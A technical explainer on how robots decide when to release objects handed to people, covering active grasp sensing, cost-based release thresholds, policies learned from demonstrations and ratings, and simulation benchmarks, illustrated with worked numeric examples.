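A robot that requires both a suitable force and a suitable head direction will release the object less often than one that checks force alone. This prevents some mistakes, such as dropping the knife when the distracted cook's knuckle brushes the handle. It also blocks some correct releases, because a cook with a firm hold may already be looking at the onions, and a mechanic under a car or a blind person may never look at the object (tests with receivers who can't see the robot come later). Head direction is also only a rough guide to attention, since someone can face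 a knife while listening to a conversation behind them.

The robot can also try to correct a false release. Parastegari and colleagues developed a robot giver that detects a falling object and grips it again. Ortenzi and colleagues explain that human givers notice a fall mainly by seeing it rather than feeling it, which led to the idea of using an optical sensor at the gripper to measure the object's acceleration.

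The robot has very little time to catch a falling object. An object falls 2 centimetres in 0.064 seconds and 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second. If the gripper's fingers cover only the top 2 centimetres of the object, the robot has to detect the fall and close them within the shorter time. A gripper that opens by only a millimetre or two at first would have a better chance of catching the object than one that springs wide open.

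Re-gripping the object can also cause a false hold. If the cook takes the knife with a quick downward movement, the sensor may register a fall, and the gripper may close on a knife that the cook already has. This could be worse than the original mistake, because the blade is between them and the cook's fingers may be moving to catch it. Re-gripping is therefore a useful backup for a plastic cup, but it doesn't justify releasing a knife less carefully.

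### Testing the grasp by moving the object

Li and colleagues have the robot move the object slightly and measure how the person's hand responds. They call this active sensing, as opposed to passive sensing, in which the robot waits for the person to apply a force.

Suppose the robot measures 1.5 newtons of upward force on the knife, which could come from a knuckle underneath or a hand round the handle. The robot can tell them apart by lowering the knife a little and then raising it. Both push up when the knife is lowered, but when it is raised, the hand pulls down and the knuckle loses contact.

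The robot starts testing when the contact force reaches 0.5 newtons. Until then, it moves the gripper towards the person's hand. Two hundred times a second, it records the vertical speed at which it is trying to move and the vertical force that the person applies. It uses the intended speed because a firm hand may stop the gripper from actually moving. It then fits a simple model to the last 200 pairs of measurements, which cover one second:

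force = −*a* × speed, when the robot is trying to move up

force = −*b* × speed, when the robot is trying to move down

Upward speeds and forces are positive, so *a* and *b* measure how strongly the hand resists in each direction. A knuckle under the handle gives a large *b* but an *a* close to zero, while a firm grasp makes both large.

The model is fitted with Bayesian linear regression, which gives a best estimate and a range of plausible values for both *a* and *b*. The ranges narrow as the robot collects more measurements. If the robot has only moved down, the range for *b* may be quite narrow while the range for *a* is still very wide.

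The robot uses this uncertainty to decide where to move next. Ten times a second, it considers 11 heights within 2 centimetres of its current position. For each one, it predicts how much movement over the next quarter of a second would reduce its uncertainty about *a* and *b*, then subtracts a penalty that grows with distance. It chooses the height with the best result. If it has just learned about *b* by moving down, it will therefore tend to move up.

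The robot also checks fifty times a second whether to let go. For an object of weight *L*, the person must be able, according to the model, to produce three vertical forces: 0.5*L*, 0.5 newtons upwards, and 0.5 newtons downwards. The first is meant to show that the person can support the object. The other two show that they can resist a disturbance in either direction. Li and colleagues chose 0.5 newtons because it is above the sensor's usual noise but small enough for the handover to feel smooth.

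For the 4-newton knife, the three targets are 2, 0.5 and −0.5 newtons. The robot opens its gripper only if it can achieve all three for every pair of values of *a* and *b* within the model's 99% confidence region. To check this, it takes the weakest plausible resistance in each direction and calculates the force that resistance would produce at the gripper's maximum speed.

In an example with invented numbers and a maximum speed of 0.1 metres per second, if the smallest plausible value of *b* is 30 newtons per metre per second, the hand can push up with at least 30 × 0.1 = 3 newtons.

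| Contact | Least upward force | Least downward force | Robot's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knuckle under the handle | 3.0 N | 0 N | Hold, because the −0.5 N target fails |
| Fingers loosely round the handle | 1.1 N | 0.7 N | Hold, because the 2 N target fails |
| Firm grasp, tested only by moving down | 3.0 N | Not yet known | Hold and test by moving up |
| Firm grasp, tested in both directions | 3.0 N | 1.2 N | Release |

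The upward target of 0.5 newtons makes no difference here, because a hand that can supply 2 newtons can also supply 0.5. It matters for objects that weigh less than 1 newton, because half their weight is less than 0.5 newtons. Without it, a hand could pass the upward part of the toothbrush test with 0.1 newtons.

Twelve people tested the method with 30 kinds of rigid object. Each person received ten objects with each release method, making 120 handovers per method.

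| Release method | Firm grasp at release | Handovers out of 120 | Workload (lower is better) | Usability (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active sensing | 97.5% | 117 | 34.6 | 63.5 |
| Any force above 1 N | 67.5% | 81 | 28.9 | 67.9 |
| 80% of the weight | 65.0% | 78 | 39.3 | 56.5 |

This is a large improvement in reliability, and the comparison is reasonably fair because all three methods used the same arm and camera, and Li and colleagues set the parameters for all three in the same pilot study. The weight rule came last on all three measures, perhaps because it made both kinds of error. Several participants called it inconsistent or unpredictable. One participant said the robot sometimes took too long to check with active sensing, and Li and colleagues accept that the extra movements may slightly prolong the handover.

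The test conditions probably made the forces easier to interpret than they would be in a kitchen. Li and colleagues asked participants not to move too quickly or forcefully after grasping the object, and blindfolded them, partly so they couldn't compensate for the robot's mistakes by watching it. A cook in a hurry might snatch the knife before the robot had finished testing.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail if the receiver pushes hard from the side. Suppose the cook presses a flat palm against the side of the handle with 5 newtons, and the friction is again half the pressing force. The palm can then resist vertical movement in either direction with up to 2.5 newtons, which is enough to meet all three targets even though the cook isn't holding the knife. When the gripper opens, nothing holds the handle against the palm, and the knife falls. Testing sideways as well should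 catch this, because a flat palm can push the handle but can't pull it, though the extra test would take more time.

The three targets also leave out some of what makes a grasp firm. A cook who can supply 2 newtons may still be unable to carry a 4-newton knife or stop it from rotating. Someone pinching the end of the handle might resist small vertical movements, but the blade could swing down as soon as the robot let go. Li and colleagues' high success rate suggests this was rare with their objects. A designer whose robot will hand over knives should still test for it, for example by turning the gripper slightly and measuring the torque.

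Active sensing also helps someone judging the robot, because the robot records evidence about the receiver. A passive robot's log might show only that it measured a force of 1.5 newtons and let go, whereas a log from Li and colleagues' robot would show how the receiver's hand resisted in each direction. An investigator could use that to check whether the decision to release was reasonable.

### Weighing a dropped object against a tug

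No release method is always right, so a designer has to decide how strong the evidence of a firm grasp must be before the robot lets go. This depends on how bad each error is. Let *D* measure how bad a false release is, and *H* how bad a false hold is (*H* here is a number, not the set of permitted receivers). Let *p* be the probability that the receiver has a firm grasp. For simplicity, assume that anyone with a firm grasp wants to take the object, and that correct decisions do no harm.

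If the robot lets go, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *D*. If it holds on, the expected cost is *p* × *H*. Letting go is better when

(1 − *p*) × *D* < *p* × *H*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*).

If the two errors are equally bad, the robot should let go once a firm grasp is more likely than not. If a false release is 20 times as bad, it should wait until *p* exceeds 20/21, or about 0.95. The table gives some examples of how bad each error might be.

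| Handover | Cost of a false release | Let go when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Soft toy to an adult who is tired of waiting | *D* = *H*/4 | 0.20 |
| Wooden spoon | *D* = *H* | 0.50 |
| Full mug of warm tea | *D* = 20*H* | 0.95 |
| Unsheathed knife | *D* = 100*H* | 0.99 |

These costs depend on the receiver as well as the object. A spanner dropped onto a workbench makes a noise, but one dropped onto a mechanic's face could break a tooth. A false hold is a minor nuisance to most people, but it could pull a frail person off balance. The robot therefore needs information about the receiver both to set the threshold and to estimate whether *p* has passed it.

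With this rule, the robot can also treat gaze as evidence of a firm grasp, which is better than refusing to release whenever the receiver looks away. Suppose the force readings give *p* = 0.9, and that 75% of people with a firm grasp are facing the object, compared with 25% of people without one. If the cook is facing the knife, *p* rises to 0.96. If not, it falls to 0.75. With a threshold of 0.95, the robot would let go in the first case and hold on in the second. But strong enough force readings can outweigh the cook looking away. If they had given *p* = 0.99, *p* would fall only to 0.97, and the robot would still let go.

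It also shows when active sensing is worth the delay. With *p* = 0.9 again, *D* = 20 and *H* = 1, letting go immediately has an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2, and refusing to let go has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If a second of testing would almost settle the question and the delay adds a loss of only 0.1, testing is much better than either. For the wooden spoon, letting go immediately has an expected loss of only 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so the test would gain nothing.

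Getting a trustworthy value of *p* is the hard part. The 99% in Li and colleagues' method can't be used directly, because it is confidence about how strongly the hand resists, assuming that the model is right. When a palm is pressing on the side of the handle, that confidence can reach 99% even though the person hasn't grasped it. A designer could instead estimate *p* from how often people had a firm grasp when the robot let go in tests, or train a policy to estimate it from demonstrations recorded with touch sensors.

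Li and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of when releasing is worthwhile. Active sensing failed in 3 of 120 handovers. Even if all three failures were false releases, the receiver had a firm grasp in 97.5% of releases. At that reliability, releasing is worthwhile if a false release is less than 0.975/0.025 = 39 times as bad as a false hold. For the 1-newton rule, whose failures were mostly early releases, the limit is only about 2 times as bad.

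By this calculation, active sensing is good enough for the mug listed in the table, but not for the unsheathed knife. The evidence for the mug comes from only 120 handovers, so the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 7%, which would reduce the figure of 39 to about 13. Someone building a robot to hand over knives would need many more trials, using blunt objects with a similar weight and balance to a knife.

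The loss from a false hold also grows with time. A cook may not notice a delay of a tenth of a second but will be annoyed after five seconds, and may start to yank the knife. As *H* rises, the threshold falls, so a robot that only followed the rule would eventually let go without any more evidence that the cook had a firm grip. To avoid this, the robot can be given a third option: asking the cook to let go, then putting the knife down on the worktop. Suppose *D* is 100, *H* has risen to 25 and *p* is stuck at 0.85. The expected loss is then 15 for letting go and about 21 for holding on. If the loss from the third option is 5, the robot should choose that.

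## Training a policy on what receivers expect

A designer can write a release rule by hand and set its threshold, but nobody could write down how every cook expects to be handed a knife. The alternative is to train a policy, the rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does, on recorded handovers or on receivers' judgements. The robot then learns behaviours that nobody had to specify, and some of them may be bad.

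### What the robot has to work out

Because no sensor measures the receiver's purpose, readiness or expectations, roboticists often model the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The robot keeps a belief, which gives each possible receiver *h* a probability *b*(*h*), and updates it as evidence arrives. In the simplest case, it picks the action *a* with the lowest expected cost, as in the release rule:

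expected cost of *a* = sum over all *h* of *b*(*h*) × *C*(*a*, *h*)

Here *C*(*a*, *h*) is how bad action *a* is when the receiver is *h*. A full POMDP also accounts for what the robot will learn from the action and what it can do next.

Suppose a hospital robot is bringing a patient a mug of hot tea and doesn't know which hand the patient will use. In this invented example, the penalty for turning the handle the wrong way is 10. The penalty is 2 for asking, because it interrupts the patient, and 3 for putting the mug on the bedside table, because the patient has to reach for it.

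| Action | Cost if right hand | Cost if left hand | Expected cost, 60% sure of right | Expected cost, 90% sure of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the handle for the right hand | 0 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Turn the handle for the left hand | 10 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Ask, then turn the handle | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Put the mug on the table | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The robot should ask if it is 60% sure which hand the patient will use, and hand over the object without asking if it is 90% sure. If the patient is on the phone and the penalty for asking is 5, placing the object on the table becomes the best choice at 60%, because it works for either hand.

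People who are busy with something else seem to prefer that the robot put the object on a table. In *Placing Objects on Table Is Preferred over Direct Handovers* (2025), 15 people received objects either while typing or while free. When they were typing, they rated placing the object on a table higher than direct handovers for satisfaction and perceived safety.

Researchers have given robots in these models several ways to ask for information. The survey *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) describes one model in which the robot can accept a penalty to have a person tell it the full state, and another in which it asks narrower questions, for example about an object. The robot can also ask without words. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025) suggests turning the object slightly, within strict safety limits, and watching how the person responds.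 *How to be Helpful?* (2017) points out that such actions have value even though they only improve the robot's belief. The small test movements that Li and colleagues use before release are an example.

Receivers also show what they expect without being asked, through where they stand and how they move. The robot in *Timely Negotiation and Correction of Shared Intentions With Body Motion* (2019) can give an object to either hand. If the person holds out one hand, the robot goes to that one, and if they hold out both, it chooses quickly. It judges whether the person is ready from how far away their torso is and which way it faces, and it is meant to stop reaching if they turn or walk away.

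A receiver's expectations are harder to detect than their readiness, because they may not show until the robot violates them. A patient who expects the robot to let go at once looks much like one who expects it to wait for a tug. The best clue may be how the robot behaved in its last few handovers to the same person, which is a good reason to keep its behaviour consistent.

### Learning from human givers

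*Multimodal Human-Intent Modeling for Contextual Robot-to-Human Handovers of Arbitrary Objects* distinguishes preferences that the receiver states during the task from preferences that a model predicts from data. Predicted preferences describe the people in the data rather than the current receiver, so it matters who those people were and what the researchers recorded.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover*, recorded 1,000 handovers between people in which the receiver was walking. In 900 of them the receiver walked straight to the giver, and in the other 100 they wandered or paused. When the robot meets a new receiver, it compares their walk so far with every recorded walk, by position and direction. It then picks the most similar recordings and averages what those givers did next, with weights proportional to

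similarity = *e*^(−distance between the two walks).

Suppose the two closest recordings have distances of 0.1 and 0.8. Their similarities are 0.90 and 0.45, so their weights are about 0.67 and 0.33. If the giver in the closer recording held the object at a height of 100 centimetres and the giver in the other held it at 115, the robot aims for 105.

The predicted position of the giver's hand was off by about 5.5 centimetres for direct walks and 6.2 for the unusual ones on recordings held back from training. Eight people then tried the system on a real robot and rated it 4.3 out of 5 for comfort, compared with 3.1 for a robot that delivered the object only once they had entered a set area. The average handover took 3.2 seconds instead of 6.9.

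This is good evidence that people who are walking prefer a robot that adapts to their movement. It doesn't show that training on human recordings caused the preference, because nobody tested a robot that followed walkers without that training. From the recordings, the robot learned only where to put the object. It kept the gripper level and released at a fixed force, so it learned nothing about handles or grips.

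Recordings can contain evidence about the receiver's readiness if the receiver has something else to do. *3HANDS Dataset* (2025) contains recordings of pairs in which the receiver was busy, and the researchers used them to train models of the handover's path, end point and start time for a robot arm worn on the body.

*Safety and Naturalness Perceptions of Robot-to-Human Handovers* (Megyeri, Wiederhold and colleagues, 2025) studies how people perceive a robot that uses data to mimic human givers. It makes sense to treat safety and naturalness as separate questions, because copying people could achieve one without the other. For example, a robot that copies a human giver's early release but can't see the receiver's fingers may look natural and still drop the object, because it lacks the information a human giver uses to decide when to let go.

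The policy in *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant* learned from sessions in which a human operator controlled the robot remotely, so the receivers in the data were reacting to a robot. The trained policy completed handovers in the same crafting task, though it had room for improvement compared with the operator.

### Learning from receivers' feedback

Because human givers can only guess what receivers like, Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee (2016) asked receivers to judge the handovers in *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback*. A robot handed over a 1.5-litre water bottle, and the receiver either scored the handover from 1 to 10 or said whether it was better than another one. Software used these answers to estimate a reward, a number for how good each handover was. Each update then moved the policy towards settings with a higher estimated reward,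 with a limit on how far it could move.

The policy controlled seven settings, including the arm's stiffness, how firmly the fingers held on, and the distances at which the robot started and stopped following the hand, and adjusted them to the speed of the approaching hand. The first update used 40 handovers, and each later one used ten more. Over five repetitions of the whole process, the average estimated reward rose from 6.8 to about 8.

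Feedback made the arm softer in most directions, so it gave way when someone took the bottle. The fingers didn't move until the person supported at least 80% of the bottle's weight, up from half at the start. When the person's hand moved faster, the arm softened further and the fingers held on even longer. The robot therefore became slower to start letting go, although people disliked handovers in which it failed to release. But Kupcsik and colleagues tested one object with a small number of people, and the policy did not account for how the person responded during the handover.

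Comparisons are easier to give than scores. The usual way to turn them into rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers handover A to handover B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(reward of A − reward of B))).

If the rewards are equal, this probability is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, it is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference between rewards matters, so adding 100 to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a high reward doesn't mean that a handover is safe.

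Kim and colleagues also used comparisons to tune their robot's stiffness, damping, how far ahead it predicted, and the force at which it released. Eight participants then each compared the tuned robot with one using random settings five times, and chose the tuned one in 29 of the 40 comparisons (72.5%). Under a logistic model, that corresponds to a reward difference of 0.97; Kim and colleagues and Kupcsik and colleagues both used a similar model based on the normal curve. Random settings are easy to beat, and 40 choices by eight people are weaker evidence than one choice each by 40 people.

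A figure of 73% can also arise either because everyone slightly prefers A and answers a bit inconsistently, or because 73% of people always want A and the rest always want B. The model assigns the same reward difference in both cases, even though giving everyone A is right in the first case and wrong for more than a quarter of people in the second.

### When receivers want different things

Suppose 100 patients compare two ways of being handed a mug. Sixty want the handle turned for the right hand. The other 40 have a drip or a sling on the right arm and want it turned for the left. If software pools their answers into a single reward, the right-hand version scores higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. A policy that maximises this reward always turns the handle for the right hand, even for the 40 patients who want it turned for the left.

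More data from the same ward won't help, because the estimate already describes the group correctly. Choosing at random in proportion to the answers gives the right orientation in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of handovers, compared with 60% for always turning the handle to the right. Averaging is even worse, because if the two groups want the handle at +90 and −90 degrees, the weighted average is +18 degrees, which suits neither. Kim and colleagues' method averages two human givers' heights, which is relatively harmless because a height between two good heights is usually good too.

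The policy needs a cue that separates the two groups, such as which hand the patient holds out. If this cue is correct 90% of the time for both groups, a policy that follows it gets 90% of the handovers right, and the minority's error rate falls from 100% to 10%.

A weak cue makes no difference at all. If the cue is correct with probability *q*, then among patients who appear to want the left, the share who really do is

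0.4*q* / (0.4*q* + 0.6 × (1 − *q*)).

This exceeds one half only if *q* is above 0.6. If the cue is correct 55% of the time, a policy that maximises the pooled reward still turns every handle to the right. The robot could instead ask the receiver, as in the earlier table.

Researchers also have to record the cue that the policy should respond to. Kim and colleagues' path model takes only the receiver's position on the floor as input, so it cannot learn to treat left-handed people differently. They acknowledge that their tuning assumes one best setting for everyone, although people differ in height and walking speed.

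In *Optometrist's Algorithm for Personalizing Robot-Human Handovers*, Gupte, Suissa and Edan (2023) had 30 people each tune the robot for themselves instead of pooling their preferences. Each person tried two versions and chose the better one, as in an eye test, and the software then changed the setting by a small step. Tuning speed, position and release force took 10 to 12 minutes and about 40 handovers. People ended up with different settings. Twenty-two kept the handover in the centre, and the other eight all moved it to the side of their dominant hand. Handedness therefore looks useful for predicting which side a person will prefer, at least among people who don't prefer the centre.

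Some of the differences between people's versions may be noise. When Gupte and colleagues later mixed each person's own version with slightly altered ones, people picked their own 75% of the time if the speed had changed, but only 53% of the time if the position had. Guessing would give 50%. Personal tuning is probably worth the time for someone who will use the robot daily. A hospital visitor won't sit through 40 handovers to tune the robot, so it has to rely on cues.

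Pooling also ignores how much a mistake harms each person. Suppose a wrongly turned handle is a nuisance to the 60 but three times as bad for the 40, because they may grab the hot side. If the nuisance counts as 1, turning the handle right for everyone causes an average harm of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 per handover, and turning it left causes 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The robot should then favour the minority. Comparisons alone would not reveal this, because each answer counts equally, however harmful the mistake would be.

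### Demonstrations in which the receiver announces the pull

A score given afterwards covers the whole handover, so it is little help in judging the half second in which the robot had to decide whether to let go. In *Temporal Tactile Encoding and Compliance for Intent-Aware Robot-to-Human Bimanual Handover*, Marra, Berti and colleagues (2026) had receivers mark that moment. An operator wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled a humanoid robot, which held a box in both hands and had touch sensors on four fingertips of each hand. The receiver said aloud when they began to pull in earnest, and the operator released the box about a second later.

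Eight people each gave 50 demonstrations, half with an arm controller that yields to pulls and half without. They worked in sets of five, and most of the sets included misleading behaviour before the real pull:

- an ordinary handover
- hands close to the box without touching it
- a grasp with forces in the wrong direction
- interrupted touches with forces in arbitrary directions
- a random mixture of these

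A robot trained only on smooth handovers could learn to release the object at any touch, because every touch in its data leads to a release. This robot's training data also included many touches after which the operator kept hold of the object.

Marra and colleagues then trained a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, which it chooses ten times a second. They first compared two ways of giving it the touch data. One version received the current force on each fingertip as 24 numbers (eight fingers, three directions each). The other received a summary of about the last 0.9 seconds. A separate network had learned to compress 64 successive readings, or 1,536 numbers, into 24 while preserving the directions of the forces and how they changed.

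Both policies were tested on ten difficult recorded episodes with shakes, taps and pushes in the wrong direction. The predicted distance between the hands crossed the threshold for opening 51 times with the policy that used instantaneous force and 3 times with the policy that used touch history. The instantaneous-force policy also made four false openings longer than 1.5 seconds when the robot should have been holding on, while the touch-history policy made none.

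This difference is large, and the policies differed only in their touch data. But the live trials were a better test. In this one, a policy that never opened its hands would have scored zero, and neither policy was controlling a robot, so nobody could react to its mistakes.

Ten new people tried three versions of the robot, with ten trials each. In five "release" trials, the robot was supposed to let go of the box after a pull, which was sometimes weak or slow. In five "hold" trials, it was supposed to hold on for 30 seconds while the person grasped the box without pulling, tapped it, pushed it the wrong way or gave it short tugs. The person then took the box properly.

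| Measure | Touch history and yielding arms | Yielding arms only | Touch history only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outcome | 93% | 54% | 82% |
| Released within 2.8 seconds of a real pull | 92% | 45% | 80% |
| Median delay before release | 1.70 s | 2.35 s | 2.00 s |
| Peak pull | 4.07 N | 4.67 N | 4.74 N |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 6.2 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Ranked first, out of 10 people | 9 | 1 | 0 |
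| Rated safest, out of 10 people | 10 | 0 | 0 |

In one trial, two brief tugs reached 3.8 newtons, the same as the genuine pull that followed, so a threshold on force alone could not have distinguished them. The robot held on through the tugs, which lasted about 0.2 seconds each, and let go when the pull lasted about 1.5 seconds.

The yielding arms move when someone leans on the box, and without touch data, the policy seems to have treated this movement as a pull. It passed only 10% of the trials in which people grasped the box and didn't pull. With touch data and stiff arms, the robot made better decisions, but people sometimes pulled the box free before the robot's hands had finished opening, and the box fell in 4% of trials.

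The yielding follows a simple rule. For each hand,

50 × displacement + 40 × speed of displacement = total force on the fingertips.

If the units are newtons and metres, a steady pull of 4 newtons moves the robot's hand 4/50 metres, or 8 centimetres, with about 63% of that movement in the first 0.8 seconds. The person feels the robot giving way while the slower policy is still selecting an action.

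The full system succeeded in 93% of trials, and six of its seven failures were false releases. It let go wrongly in 12% of the hold trials and failed to release properly in 2% of the release trials. Four of the six false releases came from short tugs. The 12% figure is somewhat harsh, because the hold trials were meant to be misleading and in at least two of the six the participant had pulled much as if taking the box. Still, false releases are the more dangerous error with a knife, and all ten participants rated this version the safest.

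The robot also learned to release objects slowly. In the demonstrations, the delay from pull to release averaged 1.33 seconds, because the operator deliberately waited for the person to take the weight and for the sensors to register it. The 2.8-second limit is that average plus two standard deviations. A release therefore counts as prompt if it is no slower than most of those in the demonstrations, but the robot is still far slower than a human giver. The delay probably prevents some drops.

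Li and colleagues object that learned release rules carry hidden assumptions from their training data, for instance that receivers always pull upwards. Marra and colleagues' robot releases the box only after a sustained pull towards the person, so someone who takes a firm hold and waits without pulling won't get it. The receivers in the demonstrations also announced when they started pulling, but a person can pull without a firm grasp. For a knife, it would be better if receivers also announced when they had a firm grasp, and if some demonstrations showed them pulling with a poor one.

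### Errors that the training signal hides

Receivers often correct a robot's mistakes, so those mistakes don't show up in the data. If a robot presents 30 of 100 mugs badly and people still take 27 of those, the recorded success rate is 97%. If an improved robot presents only 10 badly and people still take nine of them, the rate is 99%. The improved robot makes a third as many mistakes, but the training signal rises by only two percentage points.

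People seem to adapt to robots during handovers. Scheidemann and colleagues found that their system improved the measured quality of handovers more than people's preference for it. They suggest that people adapt without noticing in short trials, and might notice the wasted effort more with repetition. In handovers from people to robots, *Modeling Dynamic Hand-Object Interactions with Applications to Human-Robot Handovers* (2025) reports that users helped the robot when they expected it to fail.

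In *A Virtual Mechanical Interaction Layer Enables Resilient Human-to-Robot Object Handovers* (2025), 12 of 16 people preferred a robot that did most of the work when they gave it an object. The other four preferred a more cooperative robot and liked making up for its inaccuracies. If one of those four gave a learning robot a high rating, the rating would reinforce its inaccuracies.

The remedy is to measure how the receiver adjusts to the handover as well as its outcome. A camera can record how far the receiver turned their wrist, whether they used a second hand, and how long they took to start the task. Training can then penalize the policy for each. Handovers to receivers who can't compensate, because of an injury or because their other hand is full, are particularly informative.

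Ratings can also miss rare failures, because people can judge only what they experience. Suppose a quick-release setting drops the object once in 200 handovers. Someone who tries it ten times has a 95% chance of seeing no drop (0.995^10), but feels the easy release every time. A robot trained on that person's ratings will learn to release early. Most of Gupte and colleagues' participants preferred a low release force, and many wanted less than the 13-newton minimum. But even with that minimum, the robot released on a false trigger four times during the study.

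One of Marra and colleagues' ten participants ranked the robot without touch data first, valuing its smoothness over the full system's reliability. Across the group, that robot gave the correct outcome in only 54% of trials. Preferring smoothness is legitimate when the object is a cardboard box, but a robot that applied the same preference to knives would be dangerous.

Good ratings from one group may also mislead a designer about another. Kim and colleagues' participants were in their twenties and thirties, and Gupte and colleagues' were healthy students and researchers aged 19 to 38. In *Designing for Difference* (2025), people's ratings of robot behaviour followed a different pattern when the person working with the robot was elderly. Only a moderately fluent robot scored significantly better than an antisocial one. The same 112 raters rated a robot that handed things to an elderly person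 higher than one that didn't, with average scores of 54.7 and 48.0. They were judging a robot with an elderly partner, and an elderly receiver might judge it differently.

### Fixed limits around a learned policy

Designers usually respond to these problems by restricting what the policy can do. A fixed layer of software reduces or blocks any movement that breaks a limit. If the policy outputs a speed of 40 centimetres per second and the limit is 25, the arm moves at 25. Limits can also apply during training. Kim and colleagues' software searched only release forces between 5 and 20 newtons and selected 7.1. Kupcsik and colleagues restricted the robot's workspace and chose starting settings that gave it a firm enough grip to avoid dropping the bottle before it had learned anything.

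Gupte and colleagues' minimum release force shows why a fixed limit is useful. Participants' preferences pushed the release threshold down, but the minimum stopped it at 13 newtons.

But the limit also assumes something about receivers. A healthy student can easily pull with 13 newtons of force, but a frail patient may not be able to, so a minimum that prevents drops for the student can cause a false hold for the patient. Limits on speed and force also don't cover orientation. A robot could bring the mug slowly, stop at the correct distance and release at the permitted force, but still present the handle on the wrong side to all 40 patients in the earlier example.

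A stronger safeguard would also check the receiver's grasp. The robot could open its hands only when both the learned policy and a separate test, such as Li and colleagues' small movements, indicate a genuine grasp. Suppose the policy wrongly accepts 12% of misleading contacts and the test wrongly accepts 5%. If their errors were independent, both would accept only 0.6%. Requiring both would also cause more false holds. If the policy accepts 98% of genuine grasps and the test accepts 97%, both would accept only about 95% under the same assumption.

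The policy's errors are unlikely to be independent of the test's. Someone who steadies themselves on the box with a long, hard pull could pass both checks, the policy because the pull lasts and the test because the hand resists in both directions. The designer would have to try the two checks together, using contacts chosen to make both give the wrong result.

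## Checking the policy in simulation and by formal verification

Using real knives and real cooks to find out when a robot lets go too early could injure the cooks. In a simulation, a designer can try thousands of awkward contacts without that risk. Because the same robot behaviour can be safe with one receiver and unsafe with another, a check without people has to include a model of the receiver, even if that model is only a hand fixed in mid-air.

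The designer wants to know whether the robot is safe with everyone in the permitted set, H. Passing the check with every receiver in the model's set, M, shows this only if M includes everyone in H and the model represents the robot accurately. If M contains only cooks who grip the handle and watch the knife, a robot can pass every check and still drop the knife when a distracted cook brushes the handle with a knuckle.

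### A benchmark with a motionless hand

R2HandoverSim, which Zhang and colleagues released in June 2026, uses a very simple model of the receiver. In each trial, the simulator places a hand at random within the robot's reach and keeps it still. The planning method under test supplies two poses, one for gripping the object and one for delivering it. The simulator then fixes one of 16 objects in the gripper, so the robot doesn't have to pick it up and the object can't slip.

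A trial has to pass up to five tests. The table applies them to an invented case, in which the robot grips a knife by the blade, close to the handle, and stops with the tip 5 centimetres from the receiver's palm and pointing at it.

| Test | The trial passes if | Result for this knife |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | The part between the gripper's fingers is at most 85 mm wide | Pass: the blade is thin |
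| Plan | The robot can reach the delivery pose without hitting the hand | Pass: the tip stops short |
| Reach | Some part of the object enters a ball 20 cm across, centred 12 cm in front of the palm | Pass: the tip is inside the ball |
| Affordance | The gripper's fingers don't cover the part the receiver needs | Pass: the handle is free |
| Safety | The arm and gripper don't touch the hand on the way | Pass: only the blade is near it |

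The knife handover passes all five tests, even though the cook would have to reach past the blade to get to the handle, because none of the tests measures which way the object faces.

In the benchmark, the motion planner is meant to reject paths on which the held object, the arm or the gripper would hit the hand. Every method still had some trials in which the arm or gripper touched the hand. If the planner missed those contacts, it may also miss contacts with the blade, and the simulator would count a trial with blade contact as safe.

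The order of the tests also makes the methods look safer than they are. Each failed trial counts only under the first test it fails, and safety is tested last. With objects that have a handle or another part the receiver needs, the Handover-VA method touched the hand in 12.6% of all trials. But only 51.6% of its trials reached the safety test, so it touched the hand in about 24% of those. By the same calculation, Contact-Handover's rate rises from 5.0% to about 8%, and Intent-Handover's from 7.2% to about 10%.

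The simulation stops when the object arrives, and the gripper never opens, so neither a false release nor a false hold can occur. The simulated hand is motionless, so it can't snatch at the knife or flinch from it. A good score on this benchmark is therefore evidence about the robot's grip, path and delivery point, but not about when it lets go.

### Simulated scores and 600 real handovers

Zhang and colleagues then tried the four methods on a real arm. Each of 30 people received five objects with each method, for 600 handovers in all. Two of the objects were things like a bowl, which people can take in many ways, and three were things like a screwdriver, which has a part the receiver needs.

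The published comparison uses a simulated average that weights the two groups of objects equally. The real trials contained more of the harder objects, so a fairer comparison would weight the simulated results 40% for the easier group and 60% for the harder group.

| Method | Simulated success, reweighted | Real success | Published difference (points) | Difference after reweighting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
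| Intent-Handover | 67.5% | 73.3% | +5.4 | +5.8 |
| FC-Handover | 57.4% | 63.3% | +3.7 | +5.9 |
| Handover-VA | 49.3% | 60.0% | +8.1 | +10.7 |
| Contact-Handover | 64.0% | 56.7% | −9.5 | −7.3 |

Three methods did better with people than in simulation. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to participants turning their wrists and changing their angle of approach to suit the object, which the simulated hand could not do. Simulation therefore underestimated how often handovers would succeed, but some of the extra successes came from people making up for the robot's mistakes. This hardly matters when the object is a bowl, but with a knife it may mean that people have to move their fingers around the blade.

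People rated Contact-Handover the least safe, even though it made few hand contacts in simulation. It was also the only method that did worse in reality than in simulation. The four methods ranked in the same order on safety ratings as on real success rates, so people may have felt less safe with robots that had just failed in front of them. Participants rated each method once, after all five handovers, so the results can't show how safe they felt when a handover worked. Collecting a rating after every handover would make it possible to compare only the successful ones.

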